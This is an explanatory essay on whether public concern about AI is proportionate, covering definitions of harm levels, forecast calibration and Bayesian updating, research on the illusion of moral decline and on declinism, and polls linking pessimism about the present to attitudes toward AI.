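# Is present concern about AI proportionate? Judging technological risk when people tend to underrate their own time

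## What has to be judged: an era, a technology and the concern about it

Concern about a technology is proportionate when worry and precaution match the probability of a harm, its size and what people can do about it. People disagree about whether present concern about artificial intelligence (AI) meets that standard, and part of the disagreement is about the people who worry. In many countries and periods, people have judged their own time to be worse than the past, and many have met new technologies with fears that later looked excessive. A sceptic can reasonably suspect that fear of AI comes from the same habit. But some past warnings were right, and some dangers stayed small because people acted on the warnings, so the suspicion needs testing before it can count for much.

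Testing whether concern about AI is proportionate means judging the era, the technology and the concern separately. A mistaken view of the era may not affect how people see the technology, and a fear based on a mistake can still be proportionate to the danger.

### Three judgements about an era

Someone who says "these are bad times" may be judging how good life is now, in health, safety, income or conduct, or whether things are getting better or worse. A third judgement, which is easily overlooked, is how much the present matters for what follows.

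People can make two well-known errors when they judge their own era. Declinism is the belief that a society is getting worse. Its most famous statement, Oswald Spengler's *The Decline of the West* (1918), presented the decline of Western civilization as inevitable. The sociologist Jib Fowles coined the word "chronocentrism" in 1974 for the belief that one's own time matters more than other times. A person can hold either belief without the other. Someone in 1955 could think that life was better than ever and still improving, and also that nuclear weapons made the decade uniquely important. A neighbour could think that life was bad and getting worse, but that the decade was no more important than any other.

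Underrating one's own time means judging the present to be worse, or to be declining faster, than the evidence supports. Underrating the *importance* of one's time is a different mistake, which would make people less concerned about a technology rather than more.

| Judgement about the era | If people rate it too low | If people rate it too high |
|---|---|---|
| How good it is | People overlook the benefits and safeguards they have, and a new technology looks like one more blow to a weak society: too much concern | Institutions look able to absorb any shock: too little concern |
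| Whether it is getting better or worse | The technology looks like the next stage of a decline: too much concern | Past recoveries look like a guarantee: too little concern |
| How much it matters for what follows | A danger without precedent looks impossible: too little concern | Every novelty looks like a turning point: too much concern |

Safeguards attract little notice while they work. Few passengers think about aircraft certification, and few diners think about food inspection. People who overlook safeguards underestimate both the present and what a society can do about the next hazard.

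The effects in the table are plausible but not established. A gloomy view of the present could also make people *less* afraid of a technology. For example, somebody who thinks that hospitals and governments are failing may welcome AI as a way out. To test for these effects, researchers need data on whether the individuals who underrate their time are also the ones who fear the technology, which opinion polls can't establish just by showing that many people worry about AI.

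### The sizes of harm

"Worry about AI" covers harms that differ in size by many orders of magnitude.

Social harms are the smallest in scale. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to a survey of 272 experts, lists unequal treatment of groups, leaks of personal data, false information, and worse or fewer jobs among them. In the full study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note that privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud (fraud with faked images or voices) already harm people daily. A government summary, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, also describes growing evidence of real harm from misuse and malfunction, as well as risks to the labour market. Such harms are clearly possible, so the open questions are how extensive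 they are and whether the remedies work.

A major harm event is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The threshold comes from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The two criteria set very different levels of harm. If AI caused them, a train crash that killed 50 people and a software failure that cost $100 billion but killed nobody would both qualify.

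The same survey included a question about a global catastrophe, defined as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive on a given date. Today that would be more than 800 million people. Such a catastrophe may never have happened. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades.

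Extinction is the largest of the four. Strictly, it means that no human is left alive, though the forecasting tournament described in the post counted any population below 5,000 as extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extinction needs a separate argument, because people live across the world in very different circumstances and many could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. That argument has to explain why intervention would fail, and then why survival, adaptation and recovery would too. Evidence for only one of these steps does not establish that extinction would follow.

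Sienicki and Sienicki also describe permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over the course of civilization and has no realistic way to regain it. This outcome can't be measured in deaths, because it could happen gradually through delegation while people stayed alive and even prosperous.

Ordinary usage blurs these levels. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds this on both sides of the debate. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms, and Joy Buolamwini, a critic of the focus on existential risk, moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without distinguishing them. "P(doom)", a popular shorthand for a person's estimate of existential risk from AI, is also ambiguous. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" may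 mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization.

Even exact definitions of "catastrophic" differ widely. California's law on advanced AI models, *California SB 53* (2025, AGORA's copy), sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. Saeri and colleagues set it at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or comparable intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. The threshold of 800 million people for a global catastrophe is about 16 million times California's threshold of 50.

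These differences explain figures that otherwise look contradictory. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current practices continue. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, even if AI progresses rapidly. The panels may really disagree, but a loss of $100 billion with no deaths would meet the first panel's definition of catastrophe and fall far short of the second's.

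A single verdict on "concern about AI" therefore cannot work. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% probability to a major harm event by 2050, but gave a global catastrophe by then only 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. By those forecasts, someone who expects neither is much too calm about major harm, and someone who expects both is much too alarmed about catastrophe. The general public gave the major harm event only 35%, so a population could worry too little about one level of harm and too much about another. The evidence also differs by level, since social harms leave records, whereas the case for expecting extinction has to rest on argument and indirect signs. And a society can learn from a major harm event and repair some of the damage, which it cannot do after extinction.

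### Checking a probability

A single outcome rarely shows that a forecast of 62% was wrong. Over many forecasts, people can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often things happen. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten unrelated dangers a 20% chance. If two happen, the forecasts were well calibrated. If six happen, the forecaster was too calm. If none happens, the forecaster may have been too alarmed, but ten cases are too few to be sure, because even if each danger really had a 20% chance, none of them would happen about one time in nine.

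Calibration alone gives no credit for telling real dangers from imaginary ones. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, does. For each forecast, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average the squares. Zero is perfect and lower is better. Take ten dangers of which two materialise:

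- 20% for every danger scores 0.16, because each of the two hits costs 0.64 and each of the other eight costs 0.04.
- 70% for the two that materialise and 10% for the rest scores 0.026.
- 90% for every danger scores 0.65.
- 0% for every danger scores 0.20.

Dismissing every danger scores only slightly worse than the calibrated forecast of 20%, and the gap almost vanishes as harms get rarer. If one danger in a hundred is real, a forecaster who always says 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0099, and one who always says 0% gets 0.0100. Brier scores can quickly identify a habitual alarmist, but they can hardly separate sensible caution from denial when the harm is rare and enormous, so the consequences of being wrong have to be considered separately.

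Few forecasts about the largest AI risks can be checked against outcomes, either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed forecasts of when AI will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It found that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes, which are needed to judge calibration. Saeri and colleagues say their own percentages summarise expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

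### Changing a probability

When new evidence arrives, Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, one chance that the claim is true against nine that it is false. The rule is then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose one in ten comparable past technologies did serious harm. All the comparable technologies form the reference class, and one in ten is the base rate, so the starting odds that a new technology will do serious harm are 1 to 9. If a safety test then gives a worrying result that is three times as probable from a dangerous technology as from a safe one, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

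Public fear is evidence too, and the same arithmetic applies to it. Suppose people fear 90% of the technologies that turn out dangerous and 80% of those that turn out safe. The likelihood ratio is 90/80, or 1.125, so public fear moves the odds of danger from 1:9 to 1:8 and raises the probability from 10% to about 11%. If people fear nearly everything new, their fear is very weak evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence of safety either. Someone who shows that fear of AI comes from general pessimism can ignore that fear, but is then back at the base rate of 10%, with all the other evidence still to weigh.

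People can give different estimates of a risk when asked for odds instead of a percentage, even though the two are mathematically equivalent. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to a survey in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the question used odds. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team.

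### What can become of a warning

A warning can be right or wrong, and so can the absence of one. Imagine a hundred new technologies, ten of which would do serious harm if nobody acted, and suppose that people heed every warning they get:

| | Serious harm would follow if nobody acted | No serious harm would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody warns | Correct warning: 8 | False alarm: 27 |
| Nobody warns | Miss: 2 | Correct silence: 63 |

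Of the 35 warnings, 27, or more than three quarters, are false alarms. Even so, a warning in this imaginary world more than doubles the probability of serious harm, from 10% to 23%, and the absence of one lowers it to 3%. A critic who lists only the failed alarms would miss this, because the list leaves out both the misses and the many technologies that nobody warned about.

The words "if nobody acted" also matter because when people heed a correct warning and prevent the harm, nothing happens, and from outside the warning looks like a false alarm. To tell the two apart, a historian has to work out what would have happened without the precautions, which is often hard. If people ignore a warning and serious harm follows, the outcome also counts as a miss, because the society failed to use the warning, even though the person who gave it was right.

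The work therefore begins with measuring how far people underrate their own time, since nobody can correct for a bias of unknown size. The second step is to test whether that bias affects fear of AI at all. The third is to assess whether the present is a special time, which determines how far past technologies can serve as a reference class. A count of past alarms then gives a base rate, to be adjusted up or down using evidence about AI itself. The result can be compared with the forecasts of experts and of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in scored tournaments. The choice of response comes next, because it depends on how much harm each kind of error would do as well as on the probabilities. The last step is to record the judgement in a form that later events can prove wrong, and to keep checking it against those events.

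## Measuring how far people underrate their own time

To measure how far people underrate their own time, researchers have to compare how much people think something has changed with how much it really has. Perceived change is easy to measure with surveys, but real change is harder to measure because societies have kept poor records of the things people complain about most, such as rudeness and dishonesty.

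The largest attempt so far concerns everyday morality. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) combined seventy years of survey questions with studies of their own and concluded that people in many countries believe morality has declined when it has not.

### The decline people see

The two psychologists searched the archives of the main US polling organisations for questions about whether other people's morality had changed. They found 177, which pollsters had put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, a majority said that morality had declined. The rate at which Americans reported decline did not detectably change over that period. In 59 other countries, 354,120 people answered 58 similar questions between 1996 and 2007, and a majority reported decline on 86% of them.

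Respondents seem to have meant what they said. They were more likely to report a decline over a decade than over a year, as you would expect if they believed in a steady decline. They also made exceptions where progress was plain: 59% said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and 50% said the same about the treatment of gay people.

The old polls show how many people see a decline but not how large they think it is. In 2020, Mastroianni and Gilbert asked 698 Americans to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times, on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.91 for the year 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020, a fall of about half a point in twenty years. Another 347 Americans gave average ratings of 5.20 for the year they were born, 4.89 for the year they turned 20 and 4.28 for 2020. Older participants saw a larger total decline only because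 they were looking back over more years; the decline per year was the same for young and old. Liberals and conservatives both saw a decline, but conservatives saw a larger one.

A further 319 participants blamed the decline both on individuals becoming worse as they aged and on worse generations replacing better ones.

To find out whether morality had declined, the researchers looked for questions about the present that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart. These included whether people had treated the respondent with respect all day yesterday, whether anybody had mugged or assaulted them in the past year, and whether they had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. The researchers found 107 such questions, with answers from about 4.5 million Americans between 1965 and 2020. If conduct had worsened as people believe, the answers should have worsened too, but they hardly changed.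 On average, the year of the survey accounted for less than 0.3% of the variation in answers. In 33 samples from other countries, covering 7.4 million people, the figure was below 0.2%.

### How an unchanging world can seem to get worse

Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest an explanation that combines two familiar findings. People hear more about bad behaviour than good, partly because they pay more attention to it and partly because news media report more of it. Bad memories also lose their emotional force faster than good ones. Psychologists call the resulting fondness for past events rosy retrospection. In studies published in 1997, Terence Mitchell, Leigh Thompson and colleagues followed people through holidays, including a three-week bicycle tour, and found that they remembered the trips as better than they had rated them at the time.

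A toy calculation shows how the two tendencies combine. Suppose that people behave equally well every year, and that each year someone hears of 40 good acts and 60 bad ones by strangers, and 70 good acts and 30 bad ones by friends and family. Each good act adds a point to the person's impression of that year, and each bad act subtracts one. After twenty years, the memory of a good act keeps 60% of its force and the memory of a bad act keeps 30%.

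| | Impression at the time | Impression twenty years later | Apparent change between then and now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 40 − 60 = −20 | 24 − 18 = +6 | 26 points worse |
| Friends and family | 70 − 30 = +40 | 42 − 9 = +33 | 7 points better |

Nothing in this world has changed, yet strangers seem to have become much worse, because the person compares a fresh −20 with a faded +6. Unequal fading alone would create an illusion. With 50 good and 50 bad acts a year, the apparent decline would be 15 points, and the tilt in the news raises it to 26. The same fading makes friends and family seem to have improved, because there is more good feeling to fade.

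If this account is right, the perceived decline should shrink or reverse when people judge those they know, and it should disappear for years before they were born, because they have no memories of those years. In a test of the first prediction, 283 Americans compared 2005 with 2020. They thought that people in general had become slightly worse (by 0.15 points), but that the people they knew personally had improved (by 0.23). They still thought that the younger people in their lives were worse than the older people those younger people had replaced, though by a smaller margin than in society at large.

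In the second test, Study 5b, 387 Americans rated five points in time. The averages were 5.05 for forty years before the participant's birth, 5.14 for twenty years before, 5.13 for the birth year, 4.96 for the year they turned 20, and 4.27 for 2021. Participants thus dated the start of the decline to roughly their own birth year.

Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* (2024) describes an independent replication of Study 5b with 533 people, which found the same pattern on all four comparisons. Participants rated people today 0.73 points below people in the year they themselves turned 20, and rated that group 0.31 points below people in the year they were born. The differences between earlier dates were close to zero. The replication makes it very unlikely that the pattern was a fluke, at least among Americans, but it does not establish the cause. Both teams say that biased news and biased memory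 would produce these results, but that other causes could too.

People can also be fond of their own past without thinking that society has declined. *Diverging Paths to the Self* (Feng, Wildschut and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 810 people in China and found that nostalgia did not correlate with declinism on two of three common nostalgia scales. The third scale, which did correlate with declinism, measures longing to return to a former time.

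### Objections to the finding

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander criticised the study in Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, focusing on the 107 repeated questions. Of the US questions, he found that one went back to the 1960s and three to the 1970s. Most covered roughly 2000 to 2015. They therefore provide little evidence about the decades after 1949, and Alexander doubts that ordinary people could notice a moral change over fifteen years.

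He also argues that the questions are poor proxies for morality. The one from the 1960s asks whether there is anywhere nearby the respondent would be afraid to walk alone at night. The share saying yes barely moved, from 34% to 37%, while the violent crime rate rose to about two and a half times its earlier level. One reason may be that people moved to safer suburbs. Crime is also an imperfect proxy, because the United States now imprisons three to four times as large a share of its population as in the 1960s, and people in prison can't commit crimes on the street.

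A third objection concerns the statistics. On one of the questions from the 1970s, the share of Americans who say most people can be trusted has fallen from about 45% to about 30%. Mastroianni and Gilbert class this change as negligible because the year of the survey explains only 0.8% of the variance. Alexander suspects that this measure makes a large change look small, though he says he isn't sure of the statistics.

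The arithmetic supports him, because people's answers differ much more within any single year than the average answer differs between years. If trust falls evenly from 45% to 30%, the average is 37.5% and the total variance is about 0.375 × 0.625 = 0.234. The variance between years is 0.15² / 12 = 0.0019, which is 0.8% of the total. A one-third fall in the share of trusting people can therefore "explain" less than 1% of the variance. By the same formula, the 0.3% average across all the questions is consistent with a shift of about nine percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question.

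However, trust is an awkward measure of morality because it reflects what people believe about others. If people are too quick to believe that morals are declining, trust will fall even when everyone behaves as well as before.

Alexander's deepest objection is that each generation may be right by its own standards. Someone born in 1940 might have learned that morality meant going to church, waiting until marriage, working hard and avoiding drugs. Between 1940 and 2020, by his figures, church membership in the United States fell from 75% to 50%, the share of people who had premarital sex rose from 20% to 75%, and the share of men of prime working age outside the labour force rose from 3% to 12%. As far as he could see, none of the 107 questions covered these changes. By the standards of 1940, morality really did decline. If each generation judges by the standards it learned, that would explain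 why people date the decline to around their own birth.

Several parts of the finding still hold. People report decline in nearly every survey and date it to their own lifetimes, and neither result depends on the 107 questions. The objection about short time spans also has less force for recent years. If fifteen years is too short for people to notice a change, the participants in 2020 should not have said that people had become noticeably less kind and honest since 2000. The repeated questions cover most of that period well.

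Changing standards explain disagreements about church and sex better than disagreements about kindness, since young and old probably differ little on whether it is kind to let a stranger go first. Changing standards also do not easily explain why participants saw individuals in general getting worse while the individuals they knew improved, although affection for friends could. In Study 5b, participants rated people forty years before their birth a little lower than people twenty years before it. Alexander thought this also favored his account, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance in both the original study and the repeat.

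The broad claim that morality has stayed the same since 1949 is not justified, because the older evidence is too thin and "morality" covers too many things that people weigh differently. An illusion is still the best explanation of what people report about everyday kindness and honesty since about 2000. Alexander is more sympathetic to this narrower claim, though he thinks the paper did not prove it.

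### Cooperation with strangers

Economic games avoid some of these problems because they record what people do and their rules can stay the same for decades. In the best-known game, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse. In other games, players decide how much of their money to share, and researchers measure the percentage they contribute, as *Supplementary Materials for Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* explains.

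Researchers pooled 511 American experiments of this kind from 1956 to 2017, according to Salon's *Surprisingly, studies find that Americans are actually becoming more cooperative* (2022). Cooperation among the more than 63,000 participants rose slightly, although the researchers had expected a decline, as Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *People have become more cooperative in the last 60 years* reports. When Mastroianni and Gilbert asked people to guess the trend, most believed that cooperation had fallen, even though they had an incentive to answer accurately.

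Cooperation among strangers also rose in China. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China*, pooled 254 studies from 1999 to 2019, with 29,249 participants, and found a larger rise than in the United States over a shorter period.

Most players were students in laboratories, so we can't tell from the games how the average citizen treats a stranger. But most players were students at the start of the period too, so the comparison over time is more reliable than the level in any one year. These studies are the clearest case of people getting the direction of a change wrong.

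### Complaints about "kids these days"

People often express their belief in decline by complaining about the young. In *Kids these days*, Protzko and Schooler (2019) asked American adults to compare today's children with the children of their own youth. Among 1,824 adults, most thought that children respected their elders less, and the participants who cared most about authority thought respect had fallen the most. Among another 1,500, most thought that children enjoyed reading less, and the best-read participants were the most pessimistic.

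In the study of intelligence, by contrast, the 134 participants saw no decline on average. Those with the largest vocabularies tended to see one, although scores on intelligence tests in the United States had been rising for decades. People apparently notice the failings of the young most in the things they themselves do well. General pessimism does not explain this, because participants who respected authority were no more likely to think that children were becoming less intelligent.

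The researchers suspected that people use their present selves to fill gaps in their memories. Someone who likes reading, for example, might assume that children liked reading when they were young. To test this, the researchers gave 1,500 adults a quiz on authors' names and randomly told them they had scored in the top or bottom 15% of the population. Those told they had done badly remembered enjoying reading less as children, and this memory led them to judge today's children less harshly. The effect was tiny, and the false score had no detectable direct effect on opinions of children. Memory probably contributes to the complaint, but the experiment leaves most of it unexplained.

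Protzko and Schooler (2022), in *Who Denigrates Today's Youth?*, later found the same pattern for a fault, entitlement. Among 1,264 adults, the less entitled people were themselves, the more they thought children had become entitled. Older participants also judged children more harshly than younger participants did on nearly every trait.

In *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler asked 1,500 American adults to pick possible causes of a decline among the young. About 73% chose social media, 31% television and 5% radio, though critics once made similar complaints about radio. Participants were more likely to blame a technology or custom if they had not grown up with it, even after the researchers allowed for age. But 66% of those who had grown up with social media still blamed it, against 74% of the rest, so unfamiliarity explains only part of the concern about it.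 The question told participants that children appeared to be in decline, which probably raised all the figures. The researchers took no position on which technologies do harm, so the study explains some of the suspicion but doesn't show that it is misplaced.

### Misjudging how opinions have changed

People also misjudge how public opinion has changed, but their errors do not always favour the past. In the newsletter Experimental History, Mastroianni describes a study with Jason Dana in which 943 Americans estimated how the public had answered old and recent poll questions. The 51 questions covered subjects such as gun control, immigration and interracial marriage. The average estimate was wrong on 98% of them, whereas random errors should have cancelled out. Participants overestimated the change on 57% of the questions, underestimated it on 20%, and got the direction wrong on another 20%.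 For example, they thought support for banning handguns had risen since 1987, but it had fallen.

Most of the errors fit a stereotype that the past was very conservative and the present is much more liberal. The same mistaken belief will lead a liberal to underrate the past and may lead a conservative to underrate the present.

The claim that people were wrong on 98% of the questions also relies on a very strict standard, which counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the polls by more than chance would explain. Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025), in *The accuracy of gist*, reanalysed the same data together with two other studies to test whether people knew which opinions had changed most and in which direction. The correlation between perceived and actual change was about 0.7 in all three studies, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. On average, 70% of the participants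 who guessed that an opinion had changed got the direction right.

The two analyses are compatible. People seem to overestimate how much opinion has changed, but they can still tell which opinions changed more. The worst errors came on subjects such as guns and climate, where Vartanova and colleagues suspect that people infer how opinion *should* have changed after mass shootings or extreme weather. If so, a dramatic event can mislead people about a trend even if they remember the event accurately.

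### When the definition widens

Someone may also fail to see an improvement because their idea of the problem has grown. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 coloured dots was blue. After 200 dots, blue dots became rarer for some of the students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The students who saw a steady share of blue dots did not change. Warnings that blue dots would become rarer did not stop the effect, and neither did instructions to be consistent or payment for following them. When blue dots became more common instead, the effect reversed.

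The effect also appeared in less trivial judgements. When threatening faces became rarer, participants saw more neutral faces as threatening. When unethical research proposals became rarer, participants acting as an ethics committee rejected more of the borderline ones.

Suppose a town cuts its assaults from 40 a year to 10. If residents meanwhile start counting threatening language as violence, and there are 30 cases of it a year, they will still count 40 violent incidents and see no progress. The wider definition may be an improvement, since threats do harm too. Their mistake is comparing a count that includes threats with an earlier one that left them out.

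It is uncertain how often this happens outside the laboratory. In studies of body size, people widened their idea of "overweight" for women but not for men, so Albrecht and Spektor ask in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* whether the effect depends on social context. An attempt to repeat one body-size study failed, though Clearer Thinking attributes this mainly to a design that showed too few borderline images. Rarity can also have the opposite effect. People who search scans or luggage for rare targets often become *less* ready to report one, and *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a 2026 analysis of 62 results, found that this shift was larger when people learned after each answer whether they were right. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* likewise describes feedback as one factor that can determine the direction of the shift. Citizens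 judging whether society has become more aggressive or unjust seldom get such feedback, so they seem more likely to widen these concepts than to narrow them.

### Poverty and child mortality

Beliefs about global living conditions are easier to check, because international agencies publish data going back decades. In 2017, Hans Rosling's Gapminder Foundation asked nearly 12,000 people in 14 countries whether the share of humanity in extreme poverty had almost doubled, stayed about the same or almost halved over the previous twenty years. Only 7% correctly answered that it had almost halved, when random guessing would have produced 33%. In an Ipsos survey across 28 countries that year, fewer than half knew that child mortality in poorer countries had fallen over twenty years. Worldwide, the share of children who die before five had fallen by more than half since 1990.

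A score so far below chance means that the errors lean in one direction, but not that each respondent firmly believes poverty has doubled. Graham (2022) shows in *Measuring Misperceptions?* that surveys generally fail to identify the confidently held false beliefs that commentators read into them. Some respondents may also have been thinking of poverty more broadly than the very low income that defines extreme poverty. The surveys are good evidence that people in many countries have a gloomy impression of the world, but weaker evidence that they hold it firmly.

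### Old complaints and old confidence

Writers on declinism often quote old complaints. Mastroianni and Gilbert open with the Roman historian Livy, who wrote about 2,000 years ago that his fellow citizens could bear neither their vices nor the remedies. Pollock, in *The Past Was Better*, quotes the English physician Thomas Browne, who observed in 1646 that people condemn their own age with satires borrowed from earlier ages, which proves that those ages had the same vices. Pollock concludes that the belief in decline must be false because it recurs so often.

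That conclusion is premature, because conduct can get better and worse many times over 2,000 years, and some of the people who complained may have lived through a bad stretch. Livy, for example, grew up during the civil wars that destroyed the Roman Republic. As Alexander points out, Livy's morality also included ancestral rites, martial valour and respect for patricians, and by that standard modern life would look far worse than the Rome he deplored. The quotations are also a biased sample, because writers on declinism have reason to collect complaints but not expressions of contentment. Still, they show that people complained in very different times, so a complaint alone is weak evidence that things are getting worse.

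David Hume is a better example because he tested a complaint. Many educated Europeans of his time believed that the world had held far more people in antiquity. In a 1752 essay, Hume examined the ancient evidence, found it unreliable, and remarked that blaming the present and admiring the past is rooted in human nature. By modern estimates, the world's population had instead grown from roughly 200 to 300 million in Livy's day to well over 700 million in Hume's.

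People have also thought too well of their own times. In 1919, John Maynard Keynes recalled that comfortable Londoners before the First World War had regarded their way of life as normal and permanent, and militarism and imperial rivalry as little more than newspaper entertainment. The war killed at least 15 million people. In October 1929, the economist Irving Fisher said that share prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". By July 1932, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares had fallen 89% from its peak.

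These examples also come from hindsight, and Keynes was describing from memory a way of life that had ended. Gloom was common in Europe before 1914, and there was a popular literature on the degeneration of the race. Still, Fisher made his remark before the crash, and both cases show an error that surveys about decline would not detect. The Londoner may have judged his standard of living correctly and misjudged only how secure it was. People can underrate present conditions while overrating their stability.

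### How to check a claim of decline

People get the direction of change wrong on cooperation and extreme poverty, get it mostly right on public opinion, and see no general decline in children's intelligence. Because these findings differ, it would be a mistake to mark down every pessimistic judgement by a fixed amount, and each claim needs its own check. Checking a claim means specifying what is supposed to have declined and since when, finding a data series that measured the same thing in the same way throughout that period, and then asking by whose standard the change is a loss.

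| Claim | Measured series | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "People cooperate less with strangers" | Economic games in the United States, 1956–2017: slight rise | Wrong for the people studied, mostly students |
| "People trust each other less" | US polls since the 1970s: from about 45% to 30% | Right about trust, but doesn't show that people deserve less of it |
| "Religious life has weakened" | US church membership, 1940–2020: from 75% to 50% | Right, but a loss only to those who value church membership |
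| "Extreme poverty is getting worse" | Share of humanity in extreme poverty, 1997–2017: almost halved | Wrong by a fixed standard of income |

When people can put a number on their impression, comparing it with polls also shows how large their error is. Suppose someone believes that the share of trusting Americans fell from 60% to 30% over the past fifty years. The polls show a fall of about 15 points, so half of the perceived decline is real and half is error. A critic who dismissed the belief as declinism and concluded that trust had not fallen at all would also be wrong by about 15 points.

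## Testing whether pessimism about the present explains fear of AI

A general bias towards pessimism doesn't show that a particular fear comes from it. For example, people can be wrong about whether strangers have become ruder and still be right to fear the chemical plant down the road.

In Experimental History's *The end is nigh and here's why*, Mastroianni argues that people expect the end of the world because it seems a reasonable extrapolation when things seem to have been getting worse all their lives. In polls asking Americans to name the worst time for their country in living memory, 59% chose the present in 2017 and 67% did in 2024. On this account, people already expected a disaster, and AI is the latest candidate.

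If pessimism about the present explains fear of AI, three things should be true:

- People who are gloomier about their own time fear AI more.
- The general public gives higher probabilities of harm than informed forecasters do.
- Fear does not track the evidence about AI.

### What polls on "concern" measure

Most of the evidence about public fear comes from opinion polls, which ask about several different things. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in September 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% said too slowly and a quarter said at about the right pace. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for a similar question in February, even though 16% of respondents said they were not sure. But people can think AI is moving too fast because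 they worry about jobs or schools, without expecting a catastrophe.

Answers to questions about human survival vary greatly with the wording. In September, 73% of Americans were at least "somewhat" concerned that AI could threaten human survival, though they worried much more about people using AI to harm others, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that when pollsters asked 3,008 registered voters in early summer whether AI was *likely* to make humanity extinct, 27% said yes.

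Concern can't be converted into a probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may be more concerned than someone who puts it at 20%, if the first is thinking of how great the loss would be and to the second nothing seems to help. When researchers ask for numbers, the typical answer is fairly low. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of two groups of Americans, 436 people in all, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, was 5%. The groups' averages were higher, at 20% and 15%, because a minority gave very high figures.

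Polls on concern are also weak evidence of what people would give up to reduce a risk. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. Coleman and colleagues found that 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when another group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, just behind law and order.

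### Are gloomier people cooler towards AI?

At least one team has measured declinism and attitudes to AI in the same people. Dang, Sedikides and colleagues (2026), in *Juxtaposing Nostalgia and Declinism*, asked 1,700 people in China, across three surveys, how far they agreed with statements such as "We are experiencing a decline in the quality of life". Participants then said how much they supported research on AI products or on ChatGPT. More declinist participants supported this research less. The correlations ranged from −0.22 to −0.43, so declinism accounted for between 5% and 18% of the variation in support.

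That link is modest, but it could still affect poll results. Suppose the correlation is entirely causal and applies equally to American opinions about the pace of AI. If everyone became one standard deviation less gloomy (enough to move an average person to about the 16th percentile of gloom), the share who say AI is developing too quickly would fall from 64% to between 47% and 55%. Even under these assumptions, which favor the bias explanation, about half the public would still think AI was moving too fast.

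Dang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 300 people wrote about an event from their lives that suggested decline, a nostalgic event or an ordinary one. Average support for AI research was 4.83 on a seven-point scale among those who wrote about decline, against 5.14 among those who wrote about an ordinary event. However, writing about decline also made people feel much less connected to others, and once the researchers allowed for this, declinism had no detectable effect of its own. The exercise may have lowered support by making people feel alone, whatever they believed about society. Consistent with this, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a separate online study in which people who were less lonely and less neurotic had more favourable views of AI.

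There are two further reasons for caution. The researchers sensibly dropped a statement about technology from their declinism scale, but they kept one about modern business building a better tomorrow. Someone who distrusts companies would disagree with it and might also be unenthusiastic about ChatGPT, without believing in any wider decline. Support for AI research also doesn't reliably show whether someone fears harm from AI, since a person can support the research because they think AI is dangerous, or oppose it as a waste of taxes.

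Fear of AI can also make people more pessimistic about the present. Researchers in Vienna and Munich found that the more people see AI as destroying jobs, the less satisfied they are with democracy, and concluded that the link is causal (University of Vienna, *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*). In a survey taken at one time, these people's dissatisfaction would appear to have caused their fear of AI.

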